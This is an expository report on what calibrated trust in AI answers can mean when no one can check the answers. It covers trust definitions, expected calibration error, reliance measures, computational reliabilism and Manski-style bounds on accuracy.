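# Calibrated trust in AI answers that no one can check

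## What calibrated trust means, and where it depends on checking

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a system performs. A driver has calibrated trust in a navigation system if they rely on it more on motorways, where it does well, than in old town centres, where it does badly. The idea grew out of research on automation, and Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace it to a 1987 model of how people come to trust machines that advise them. They also find that researchers still share no single definition of appropriate trust. Calibration has nevertheless become the usual aim of studies on AI advice, and Benk and Sokol (2026), who criticise this framing in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call it dominant in the field.

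Anyone who claims that trust in a system matches its performance must have some way of finding out how well it performs. A user can learn this about a navigation system in a few trips. It is much less clear what to do when an AI system answers a question and neither the user nor anyone else can check the answer. The first step is to identify exactly where the ordinary definitions of calibrated trust require a check.

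### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. The paper reviews trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, but its definition is also the one that research on AI uses most, according to *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025). In Lee and See's account, this attitude comes after a person's beliefs about a machine and before the decision to use it. That distinction matters little here, so trust can simply mean the belief that a system will do what someone relies on it to do, held while accepting the risk that it will not.

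Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one believes about it. People can have either trust or reliance without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point to people who have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capacity to do what people trust it to do.

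Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and the system's capabilities. They draw it as a diagonal on a graph, with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Overtrust, above the diagonal, leads people to misuse a system, and distrust, below it, leads them to leave a capable system unused. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and gave up the benefits of automation.

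In their account, appropriate trust requires resolution and specificity as well as calibration. Trust has resolution when large differences in capability produce correspondingly large differences in trust. It has specificity when it attaches to particular functions and moments as well as to the system as a whole. Specificity matters a good deal for uncheckable answers because a user's trust in an assistant can be right on average but badly wrong about the one function that nobody has been able to test.

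This notion of calibration is in some tension with the reason people need trust. Lee and See write that trust takes over from supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. They build on an older definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, in which people accept vulnerability "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" the other party. So trust matters most where direct observation is impractical, but placing a system on the capability axis requires looking at what it does. Lee and See also allow trust to rest on things other than a record of results. A person may understand how the machine works, or know what its designers built it for. Those are good grounds for trust, but judging whether the resulting level of trust matches the machine's capability still requires knowing that capability. On the *Royal Majesty*, the mismatch became clear only when the ship ran aground.

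### Expected calibration error

A graph of trust against capability also needs a common unit. Most studies measure trust by questionnaire (Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate of 89% of publications), and a score of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular rate of right answers. Probability provides a common unit. If a person's trust in an answer is the probability they give to its being right, their trust is calibrated when those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the answers they consider 80% likely to be right are right.

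Researchers mostly apply this yardstick to the confidence that a model attaches to its own answers. The most common measure in deep learning, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts *N* answers into *M* groups, called bins, by stated confidence. For each bin one takes the difference between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring the sign. ECE is the average of those differences, with each bin weighted by its size:

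$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(B_m) = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} z_i$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, and $z_i$ is 1 if answer *i* is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) uses this notation, which is useful because it shows that only $z_i$ depends on the correct answer.

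An invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers in the bin | Right answers (**needs the correct answers**) | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.25 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.155. The bottom row shows the sort of overconfidence that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes, where the model's stated confidence is about 95% and its accuracy is about 70%.

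Without the third column, the two columns to its left remain, since they record only what the model said, but the two to its right can no longer be filled in. The remaining columns put almost no limit on the ECE, which would be 0.835 if every answer were wrong and close to zero if the shares matched the stated confidence. Collecting more unmarked answers would not narrow that range, because they contain no information about $z_i$.

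Other measures have the same limitation. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the standard ones and finds that each requires a confidence score and a judgement of correctness for every answer. The Brier score averages the squared difference between the stated probability and $z_i$. AUROC, which measures ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

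ECE has weaknesses even when all the correct answers are known. Its value depends on the number of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also note that a model can push ECE towards zero by predicting its own overall accuracy every time. In the example above, a model that said "68%" to all 100 questions would have an ECE of zero. But its confidence would not help its user tell good answers from bad, which is the problem Lee and See describe as low resolution.

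Both confidence and correctness are harder to measure for free-form answers, because a model can phrase a right answer in many ways. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) proposes sampling a model's answer many times, having a second model group the samples by meaning, and using the frequency of each meaning as the confidence score. This provides a score where there was none, but the tests used benchmarks, which have answer keys for checking correctness.

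### Advice followed or overridden

Studies of people, as opposed to models, tend to measure reliance. They sort each decision by whether the AI's advice was correct and whether the person followed it. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct advice and override incorrect advice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw the separate verdicts the model had reached from the photographs and from the technical data, with an explanation for each. Each cell of the table gives the share of all decisions, first for the group that saw only the overall verdict and then for the other group.

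| | Advice right (**needs the correct answer**) | Advice wrong (**needs the correct answer**) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 50.8% → 58.0% | 14.1% → 16.1% (over-reliance) |
| Overridden | 24.2% → 17.0% (under-reliance) | 10.9% → 8.9% |

The row totals can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Adding up the top row from the experiment's log shows that people followed the advice in 64.9% of decisions with the plain display and in 74.1% with the richer one. Filling in the columns does require correct answers, so Mishra and colleagues had three car experts judge each listing without seeing the AI's advice.

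Whether the richer display was an improvement depends on how often the advice was right. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people had become more willing to follow both right and wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues found no sign that they had got better at telling the two apart. Their decisions improved because the advice was right in 75% of cases, a figure the experimenters had set by their choice of listings. If people had followed right and wrong advice at the same rates, but the advice had been right in fewer than roughly 47% of cases, the same change in behaviour would have made their decisions worse. No one could have detected this without knowing which advice was right.

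Many experiments refine the table by asking for a decision both before and after the advice appears. This separates people whose decision the advice changed from people who already agreed with it. The refined measures include the share of cases in which someone who started out wrong switched to right advice, and the share in which someone who started out right held firm against wrong advice. These measures are better, but they need the correct answer to mark both the advice and the person's first decision. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists the formulas alongside two that need no correct answers: the agreement fraction, which is how often the final decision matches the system's, and the switch fraction, which is how often people who first disagreed with the system switched to its answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported the agreement fraction and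 eight the switch fraction. As the review points out, neither shows whether the reliance was appropriate, so without correct answers researchers can measure only how much people rely on a system.

### When nobody holds the answers

In experiments like the one on used cars, the participants cannot look up the answer but the researcher can. This puts participants in a position similar to an ordinary user's and allows sound measurement, but it differs from a situation in which the researcher cannot look up the answer either. Benk and Sokol write that trust calibration presupposes an oracle that judges whether the AI's outputs are correct, a role the researcher fills in the laboratory.

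A calibration formula will still produce a number when no one can check the answers. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot for hiring, financial and legal questions that tracks trust while people use it. It estimates the user's trust from what the user accepts and how the user rates the system, then compares this with an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. When the gap grows too large, it issues a warning. The trustworthiness estimate starts from a general benchmark score and changes as a human observer labels events in the conversation as good or bad signs. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the system never observes actual trustworthiness and that the observer's labels do not measure the quality of the output. A small gap therefore shows only that the two estimates agree. If the user and the observer both find a wrong answer convincing, the gap can close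 even though the user's trust is misplaced.

In this report, an output is uncheckable if no one can establish whether it is correct when someone has to decide whether to trust it. This can happen for quite different reasons.

**Checking costs too much.** A buyer could get the correct answer for every used car on a website by hiring three appraisers for each one, as the experimenters in effect did for 64 listings. Nobody does this, because the fees would soon exceed what any bargain could save.

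**The outcome lies in the future.** A model gives a 70% probability that an investment will double in value. No one can find out today whether it will, however much they spend, but anyone can check in a few years.

Suppose a system produces a mathematical argument several thousand pages long, and no mathematician can tell whether each step follows from the last. The argument is either valid or invalid, but no human reader could find out which, even with unlimited time and money.

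**There is no agreed standard of correctness.** *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that there may be no single objectively correct answer when someone asks for personal or moral advice. One example is whether to leave a secure job to care for a parent.

One request can mix several of these. Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker could have checked on a map which path was shorter, but not whether they would get down safely, because that lay in the future. Which path was better depends on how the hiker weighed speed against shelter. Benk and Sokol add that advice may itself change such preferences, so the standard for judging the advice may change as the person takes it.

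The last difficulty differs from the others because, without an agreed standard, there may be no correct answer. In that case, there is no rate of correctness for trust to match. We can still ask whether the advice was well reasoned or fitted the person's values, but those questions aren't about calibration. When checking takes a lot of time or money, the outcome lies in the future, or the work is beyond human understanding, a correct answer exists but people lack access to it. Calibrated trust might still mean something in those cases, and the discussion from here on covers only them.

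### Three questions for any definition

Without the correct answers, a definition of calibrated trust has to rely on other evidence, such as past results on easier questions or agreement between systems. It also needs a premise, which we call the linking assumption, that this evidence applies to the answers no one can check. Three questions help make this assumption explicit.

1. What evidence goes in?
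2. What is the linking assumption?
3. Can anyone test that assumption without checking the uncheckable outputs?

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the third question is worth asking separately. It presents a method that uses a weaker model to improve the probabilities of a strong but overconfident one. In the paper's example, the strong model forecasts whether an investment will double. It assigns a probability of 10% to half of the cases and 70% to the other half, an average of 40%. The weaker model assigns 50% to every case. Even before any investment matures, we know that the two models cannot both be calibrated, because the share of investments that double cannot be both 40% and 50%.

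We cannot tell from the contradiction which model is miscalibrated. Kong and colleagues assume that the weaker one is calibrated and adjust the strong model's forecasts by the smallest amount that removes the conflict. With squared distance as the measure, the forecasts become 20% and 80%. They prove that the strong model's expected error falls if their assumption holds. In tests on multiple-choice benchmarks, their method cut the ECE of three families of small language models by more than 40%. If the strong model had been the calibrated one, the same adjustment would have made good forecasts worse.

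The method uses two sets of forecasts on the same unmarked questions and assumes that the weaker model is calibrated on those questions. The forecasts themselves cannot confirm this assumption. Kong and colleagues say that prior knowledge of the model or the subject may support it, as may a small set of questions with known answers. They chose a language model before its final training as their weaker model because earlier research found that such models tend to be better calibrated. Researchers could only have found that out by marking answers, so this choice relies on ground truth from earlier questions, even though the method needs none for the new ones.

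## Trust caused by trustworthiness and trust that matches outcomes

The measures described so far compare confidence or reliance with how often answers turn out to be right. Another approach is to examine what makes someone trust a system. Two patients may be equally confident in a surgeon, one because of her results and the other because of her pleasant waiting room. If her results got worse, only the patient who follows them would have a reason to reconsider.

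*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) bases a definition on this difference. Correct answers aren't part of the definition, so it might still apply when nobody has them.

### Trust in a stated contract

Jacovi and colleagues start from trust between people. A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's interest and A accepts being vulnerable to what B does. For AI systems, they replace "acting in A's interest" with keeping a contract, which is any expectation, stated or implicit, about how the system will behave. Examples include giving correct answers, protecting privacy and not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract.

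A person can therefore trust a system in one respect and distrust it in another. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, a researcher on trust in machines, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash on long ones. The contract also includes the context. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with unusual features. Similarly, "answers questions correctly" and "answers correctly the questions no one can check" are different contracts, and a system might fulfill only one.

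On this account, trust requires risk. To trust an AI credit score, a loan officer must recognize that the score could be wrong and that the borrower could default. Jacovi and colleagues therefore argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task does not measure trust.

They also argue that trust in a model's correctness depends on more than its overall accuracy. A credit-scoring model that is right only half the time on a yes-or-no question can still be useful if an explanation reveals that it is right much more often about some groups of borrowers than about others. A loan officer can then rely on it for the groups where it does well and ignore it for the rest, although its overall accuracy has not changed. But someone has to check enough answers from each group to confirm the pattern.

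Trust is warranted, in their terms, if the system's trustworthiness causes it. More exactly, a person's trust that a model will keep a contract is warranted if some theoretically possible change to the model's ability to keep that contract would change the person's trust. Otherwise the trust is unwarranted.

Their main example is a company with a large budget, which pays for both an accurate model and a polished interface. A user who trusts the model because of the interface has unwarranted trust, because they would trust it just as much if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same. The user may never be let down, since the model is accurate, but they would have no protection if it stopped being accurate.

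Jacovi and colleagues write that sociologists call trust between people justified if the other person did not betray it, which is a definition by outcome. For AI, Jacovi and colleagues deliberately define justified trust by its cause instead, partly because they consider an AI system's capabilities well defined. When no one can check the answers, this is true only in a limited sense, because the system may have a definite rate of right answers but no one has measured it.

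### Where warranted trust can come from

According to Jacovi and colleagues, a system's ability can cause a person's trust in two ways. One is through intrinsic trust, which a person gains by understanding how the model actually reaches its decisions and finding that this fits their own idea of good reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. The patient does not have to understand the studies, but does have to know that they are respectable and support the doctor's claims.

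Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour. It is like trusting a doctor because she has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a medical school known for strict examinations.

Intrinsic trust is hard to gain when the work is beyond human understanding. Jacovi and colleagues point out that laypeople cannot gain it for an expert task, however simple the model, because they do not know what good reasoning on that task looks like. Everyone is in that position with a mathematical argument that no mathematician can follow. People may still have some rough expectations, such as being confident that the number of commas in a text should not affect a model's decision, even if they could not make the decision themselves. Finding that commas do not affect the model's decision rules out one bad way of answering but leaves many others. People also need evidence from the model's internals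 to tell whether an explanation reflects its real reasoning.

Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as trust in the evaluation. They list three kinds of evaluation, and uncheckable answers cause a problem for each.

- Experts can examine a system and pass on their opinion to other people. If the experts cannot check the answers either, they have much less to pass on.
- Developers can collect data from actual use. These are the right questions, but they may come without correct answers, so that only some weaker sign of good performance is available.
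- Researchers can use test sets with known answers. These contain only questions that someone was able to answer.

In their account, an evaluation supports trust only if its cases resemble the ones on which the user will later depend, its answer key is right, conditions have not changed much since, and the score measures what the contract promises. A test set differs from a set of uncheckable questions in at least one way, because somebody could check every item in it. The claim that this difference does not affect accuracy requires a linking assumption.

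### Two users of a worsening model

Warranted trust, which is caused by a model's trustworthiness, can differ from outcome-calibrated trust, whose level matches the rate of right answers. Suppose a bad update reduces a model's accuracy from 60% to 40%. Ana notices that something is wrong and lowers her trust from 85% to 65%. Ben trusts every AI product at 60% and sees no reason to change. His trust is still closer to the model's accuracy than Ana's, even though only she responded to the update.

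| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Ana's trust | 85% (25 points too high) | 65% (25 points too high) | −20 points |
| Ben's trust | 60% (correct) | 60% (20 points too high) | 0 |

Ana's trust is warranted because the loss of accuracy caused it to fall, but it is too high both before and after the update. Ben's trust is unwarranted throughout, although it is exactly right before the update. If both periods contain the same number of answers, Ben's trust is off by 10 points on average and Ana's by 25, so a researcher who looked only at outcomes would prefer Ben's. That would change if the model kept getting worse. At an accuracy of 20%, Ana's trust would be 45%, still 25 points too high, and Ben's would be 40 points too high.

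Responding to changes does not by itself lead to good decisions. Suppose an answer is worth acting on only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. After the update, Ana and Ben both still act on the model's answers, but neither should. Ana's error is easier to repair. One batch of marked answers would show that her trust is 25 points too high, and she could subtract that excess from then on, as long as it stayed the same. Ben would need a new batch after every update. Without marked answers, neither can make the correction.

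The example also shows that the definition of warranted trust leaves out how much trust should change. If Ana's trust had gone from 85% to 84%, it would still have responded. Jacovi and colleagues treat a larger response as a sign of more warranted trust, but they give no standard for the right amount. Outcome calibration sets the amount at 20 points in this case, but only someone who knows the accuracy can use that standard.

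The literature often uses the same words for both ideas. Jacovi and colleagues write that warranted trust is sometimes called trust "calibrated" with trustworthiness, and they equate their own notion with Lee and See's calibrated trust. But on Lee and See's diagonal, the level of trust equals the level of trustworthiness, and Ana is well above it. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguish the two ideas. They call trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, and they say appropriate trust need not be warranted. Their example is a customer who trusts an online shop to some degree because of its attractive design, without much evidence about its products. If the products happen to deserve that degree of trust, the customer is in the same position as Ben before the update.

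Mehrotra and colleagues reserve "calibrated" for trust that reaches the right level through correction over time. By their definitions, Ben's original trust was appropriate but neither calibrated nor warranted. Other researchers use the words differently. One definition in Mehrotra and colleagues' review describes warranted trust as a match between a system's actual capabilities and those the user perceives, which this discussion calls outcome-calibrated trust. A study that reports "calibrated" or "warranted" trust may therefore have measured either trust caused by trustworthiness or trust that matches outcomes, and readers have to check the method to find out which.

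### Running the test without the answers

Jacovi and colleagues' definition suggests an experiment, which they describe in three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that knows the answers.
3. Measure their trust again.

The size of the change in trust then indicates how far the trust was warranted. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues considered such methods underdeveloped. Benk and Sokol now describe a version of the test as typical, except that researchers usually measure reliance instead of trust. This can mislead, because reliance may change while trust stays the same.

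When no one can check the answers, a researcher cannot run the test by replacing the model with an oracle, because building the oracle would require the missing correct answers. Improving the model's predictions is almost as hard, because the researcher would have to know that they had improved.

Handicapping the model looks more promising. Take multiple-choice questions with five options, exactly one of them right, and let the researcher replace a random half of the model's answers with random picks. Random picks are right a fifth of the time, and one can know this without an answer key. If the model's accuracy was *a*, its new accuracy is:

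$$a' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{5}$$

An accuracy of 60% falls to 40%, as it did for Ana and Ben, and an accuracy of 90% falls to 55%, but an accuracy of 10% rises to 15%. So the researcher has made the model worse only if it was doing better than chance. This is a modest assumption for most systems, although it could fail on questions where a model has learned a common misconception, and no one can confirm it from the unmarked answers. Even if it holds, the researcher knows only that accuracy fell, not by how much, because that depends on the unknown original accuracy.

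Free-form answers have no such chance rate. For these, the researcher might swap in a smaller model or give the model less time to work. The researcher would expect worse answers because these changes lower accuracy on questions with known answers, so the experiment would again need a linking assumption.

Users who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will not notice when the researcher swaps one for the other. Their trust can respond to the model's loss of ability only if they can see signs of it, such as contradictions, weaker reasoning or mistakes on easier questions. A handicapped model may also write less fluently, and trust may then fall because of the writing, much as it rose because of the polished interface in the earlier example. To separate the two causes, the researcher would need another version of the model that writes as well as the original but answers worse.

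An experiment that overcame all this would show only that people's trust responds to deliberate damage, not that it was at the right level before or afterwards. Ana's trust falls by 20 points, but so would the trust of someone who went from a correct 60% to a correct 40%, and both would get the same result on the test.

Still, a person's trust in uncheckable answers is warranted if a change in the system's ability would change that trust, whether or not anyone can make that change in an experiment.

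### Trust after fifteen minutes

People may trust a system before they have evidence that they should. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested CoSLR in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. CoSLR helps researchers write systematic literature reviews, which survey all the relevant studies on a question. Language models draft the research questions, search terms and final report. The researcher has to approve the search, select the papers and validate the report.

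Sixty-three people, most of them students and researchers in software engineering, watched a short video tutorial and then used the system for about 15 minutes each. Afterward they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted its summaries and reports without additional human checking. Twenty-two (34.9%) answered 4 or 5, which Islam and colleagues interpret as willingness to accept the output unchecked. Another 22 answered 3, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

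Fifteen minutes is very little time to learn how accurate such reports are. Much of this trust probably came from elsewhere, perhaps from the fluent text, experience with other chatbots or a general attitude to AI. The study contains a hint of the last of these. People who expressed more trust also tended to expect greater time savings (a rank correlation of 0.30), although none had completed a full review, so none could know how much time the system would save. Islam and colleagues think that the answers about time partly reflect a general disposition towards AI. They rightly avoid causal conclusions, since they analysed data collected for a usability study.

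None of this shows that the trust was unwarranted. The study did not vary the system's quality, so we can't tell whether worse summaries would have lowered the ratings. It also doesn't show that people trusted the system too much, because nobody measured how accurate the summaries were. Islam and colleagues relied on what participants reported, and did not observe whether those who gave high ratings would skip the checks. By Jacovi and colleagues' standard, the ratings might not even measure trust, since participants probably had little to lose from an error in a 15-minute trial.

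The three-step test would have been feasible here. The researchers could have given some participants a version with errors planted in equally fluent summaries and confirmed the errors by reading the papers. Checking CoSLR's summaries takes a lot of work, but people can do it. When no one can check the output, researchers who plant errors again face the problem of knowing that the altered version is worse.

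### Trusting a reliable process

Philosophers of science have dealt with a related problem in computer simulations. An epidemic simulation goes through far more steps than anyone could inspect, so scientists cannot justify their belief in its result by following the calculation. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) propose another way to justify that belief, which they call computational reliabilism.

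Reliabilism, a theory of justification developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Goldman illustrates the value of reliability with an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, which we can't infer when a bad machine makes a good cup by luck. Durán and Formanek apply this to simulations, holding that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

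In Goldman's version, the person does not have to know that the process is reliable. This makes the theory attractive for uncheckable answers, because people would be justified in believing a reliable system's answers even if no one could check them. But the theory is of little use to someone deciding whether to trust the system. It also makes justification depend on facts the person may not know. If being right more often than not is enough for reliability, Ben was justified in believing the model's answers when its accuracy was 60% and stopped being justified when it fell to 40%, though nothing had changed in his mind.

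Durán and Formanek therefore also require scientists who claim that a simulation is reliable to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons must be reliable too. Scientists do not have to inspect every step of the simulation. But if, for example, a simulation of segregation starts from a supposedly random distribution and the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, they cannot trust the results. One can then ask what makes the test of that program reliable, and so on. Durán and Formanek acknowledge that they cannot say where this chain ends.

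They name four sources of reasons:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations of the underlying model. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build models with different structures and see whether the same result appears in all of them.
- **A history of successes and failures** with the methods that the simulation uses.
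- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Validation in the ordinary sense needs ground truth. Verification needs no measurements of the world, so it cannot show that the equations describe the world correctly. Durán and Formanek say the sources differ in strength but give no way to measure the difference. Their account can therefore support a claim that a system is reliable, but Ana cannot use it to decide whether to trust the system at 85% or 65%.

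### Reliability beyond a good score

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. He defines reliability as a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record. The evidence for reliability comes from what he calls reliability indicators, which concern an algorithm's technical performance, how well it incorporates scientific knowledge, and whether it has stood up to debate and testing in the relevant communities.

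Durán uses a neural network from 2016 to explain why technical performance is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network was right about 95% of the time, but AUROC measures how well a model ranks cases, not how many it classifies correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting.

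Durán argues that even so, the network's classification of a person's face does not justify anyone in believing that the person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had access only to facial features. Its labels recorded whether someone had a conviction or was wanted by the police. A user's trust could match the network's accuracy on those labels perfectly and still be misplaced for the question the user cares about. This is a practical danger when no one can check the answers, because people are tempted to score a system against an available substitute for the correct answer.

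One objection to reliabilism about machine learning is that justification depends on how reliable an algorithm is where people deploy it, which is often lower than its accuracy on carefully prepared test data (*Machine Learning and Knowledge*, 2023). Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally, and cites Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis, though this comparison uses the clinicians' judgement as a stand-in for the right answer.

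*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a different objection. When a doctor disagrees with an opaque system, computational reliabilism settles what the doctor should do only if one of the two is demonstrably more reliable. Such cases are rare, if they occur at all, and hard to establish. When no one can check either the doctor's answers or the system's, no one can directly demonstrate which is more reliable.

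Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, develop the theory in a way that offers a partial reply. They treat the person and the AI system together as one process, whose reliability comes in degrees, so there is no need to declare either of them the winner. One indicator of this reliability is complementarity, which a team achieves on a set of cases if its error is lower than that of either member alone:

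$$L_{\text{team}} < \min(L_{\text{human}},\, L_{\text{AI}})$$

This is a low standard, because a team that is wrong 45% of the time meets it if the person alone is wrong 50% of the time and the AI system alone 48%. Ferrario and colleagues recognise the problem and want complementarity to count alongside other indicators, such as whether performance remains stable after updates. They also concede that one can calculate complementarity only afterwards, from correct answers. They add that if the correct answer were available when someone had to decide, the AI system's prediction would be redundant.

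Their proposal works best for an unchecked answer when people eventually check other answers to the same kind of question. A hospital, for example, can assess this year's diagnoses by looking at last year's patients, whose illnesses have since become clear. The proposal helps much less when no one has ever checked an answer to that kind of question, because only indirect indicators remain, such as sound programming practice and expert involvement. Those indicators count as evidence because of earlier checks. According to Durán, established methods count as evidence because practices with visible success tend to endure and less successful ones tend to disappear, which requires that someone was able to see the success.

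Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some checking, though not of the particular answer being trusted. It assumes that practices that led to true results where people could check them will also do so where people cannot. Durán acknowledges that no set of indicators guarantees reliability and that he has no complete answer to how to weigh them when they conflict. Researchers can test the assumption on questions whose answers they can check, but to apply the result to other questions, they have to decide which of the checked questions are similar enough.

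## Extrapolating from the outputs that can be checked

The simplest way to decide how much to trust uncheckable answers is to assume that they are right as often as the answers someone can check. If 95% of the checked answers are right, one gives each uncheckable answer a 95% chance of being right. Anyone who picks an AI system by its benchmark score and then asks it something no one can check is doing roughly this. An advantage of this rule over computational reliabilism is that it gives a definite number.

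Suppose a drug company asks an AI system 1,000 questions. Its staff can check 200 of the answers, and 190 of those are right. No one can check the other 800 before the company has to act on them.

### From 19% to 99%

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them are checked, and 190 of those are right. Without further assumptions, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19%, if all 800 unchecked answers are wrong, to 99%, if they are all right.

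The economist Charles Manski developed a general method for problems like this, called partial identification. Researchers usually add assumptions until their data yield a single figure. Manski instead works out every value that the data allow, and then asks how far each assumption would narrow the range. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, gives a formula that covers the example. Let *y* = 1 if an answer is right, *z* = 1 if someone can check it and *z* = 0 if no one can:

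$$P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1) \;\le\; P(y{=}1) \;\le\; P(y{=}1 \mid z{=}1)\,P(z{=}1) + P(z{=}0)$$

The lower limit is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the upper limit is 0.19 + 0.8 = 0.99. The range is always as wide as the unchecked share, so a larger sample would not narrow it. With 100,000 questions, 20,000 checks and the same success rate, the range would still run from 19% to 99%.

Even this range makes the company's position look better than it is, because the 19% includes only answers that someone has checked. The accuracy of the other 800 answers could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

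Assumptions about those 800 answers narrow the range:

| Assumption about the 800 unchecked answers | Right answers among them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 800 | 19% to 99% |
| At least half are right | 400 to 800 | 59% to 99% |
| They are right no more often than the checked ones | 0 to 760 | 19% to 95% |
| Both of the above | 400 to 760 | 59% to 95% |
| They are right exactly as often as the checked ones | 760 | 95% |

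Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The bottom row gives the most precise result and needs the strongest assumption, the simple rule's linking assumption.

The company cannot test that assumption with the evidence it has. Manski calls assumptions about the distribution of missing outcomes non-refutable, because no result among the observed cases could contradict them. The company's records can refute some claims about overall accuracy. For example, the 190 right answers rule out the claim that the system was right only 10% of the time, but nothing in the records could rule out the claim that it was right on 10% of the unchecked questions.

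### Random samples and reweighting

If the company had drawn its 200 answers at random from the 1,000, the checked answers would differ from the rest only by chance, and overall accuracy would very probably be within about three percentage points of 95%.

This works only if the staff can check any answer that is drawn. It works for the used-car listings because a buyer who can't afford to have every car appraised can still pay for a random few. It wouldn't help the drug company, because if its staff drew 200 answers at random and could check only a fifth of them, about 160 would remain unchecked and the range would again be about 80 points wide.

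Another approach is to correct for the mix of questions. Suppose that the 1,000 questions fall into three kinds:

| Kind of question | All answers | Checked | Right among the checked | Estimated right among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 350 | 150 | 147 (98%) | 343 |
| Questions about published research | 350 | 50 | 43 (86%) | 301 |
| Forecasts of whether a drug will work | 300 | 0 | unknown | 0 to 300 |

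The staff checked mostly calculations, which the system does well, so the 95% is too high for the actual mix. Reweighting applies the success rate for each kind to all the answers of that kind. For the calculations and research questions together, this gives 644 right answers out of 700, or 92%. In Manski's notation, with *v* for the kind of question:

$$P(y{=}1) = \sum_{v} P(y{=}1 \mid v,\, z{=}1)\,P(v)$$

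The formula doesn't work for the forecasts, because none have been checked and so their success rate can't be calculated. It requires what statisticians call overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. Without overlap, the company can only give a range for the forecasts' accuracy, which puts overall accuracy between 64.4% and 94.4%.

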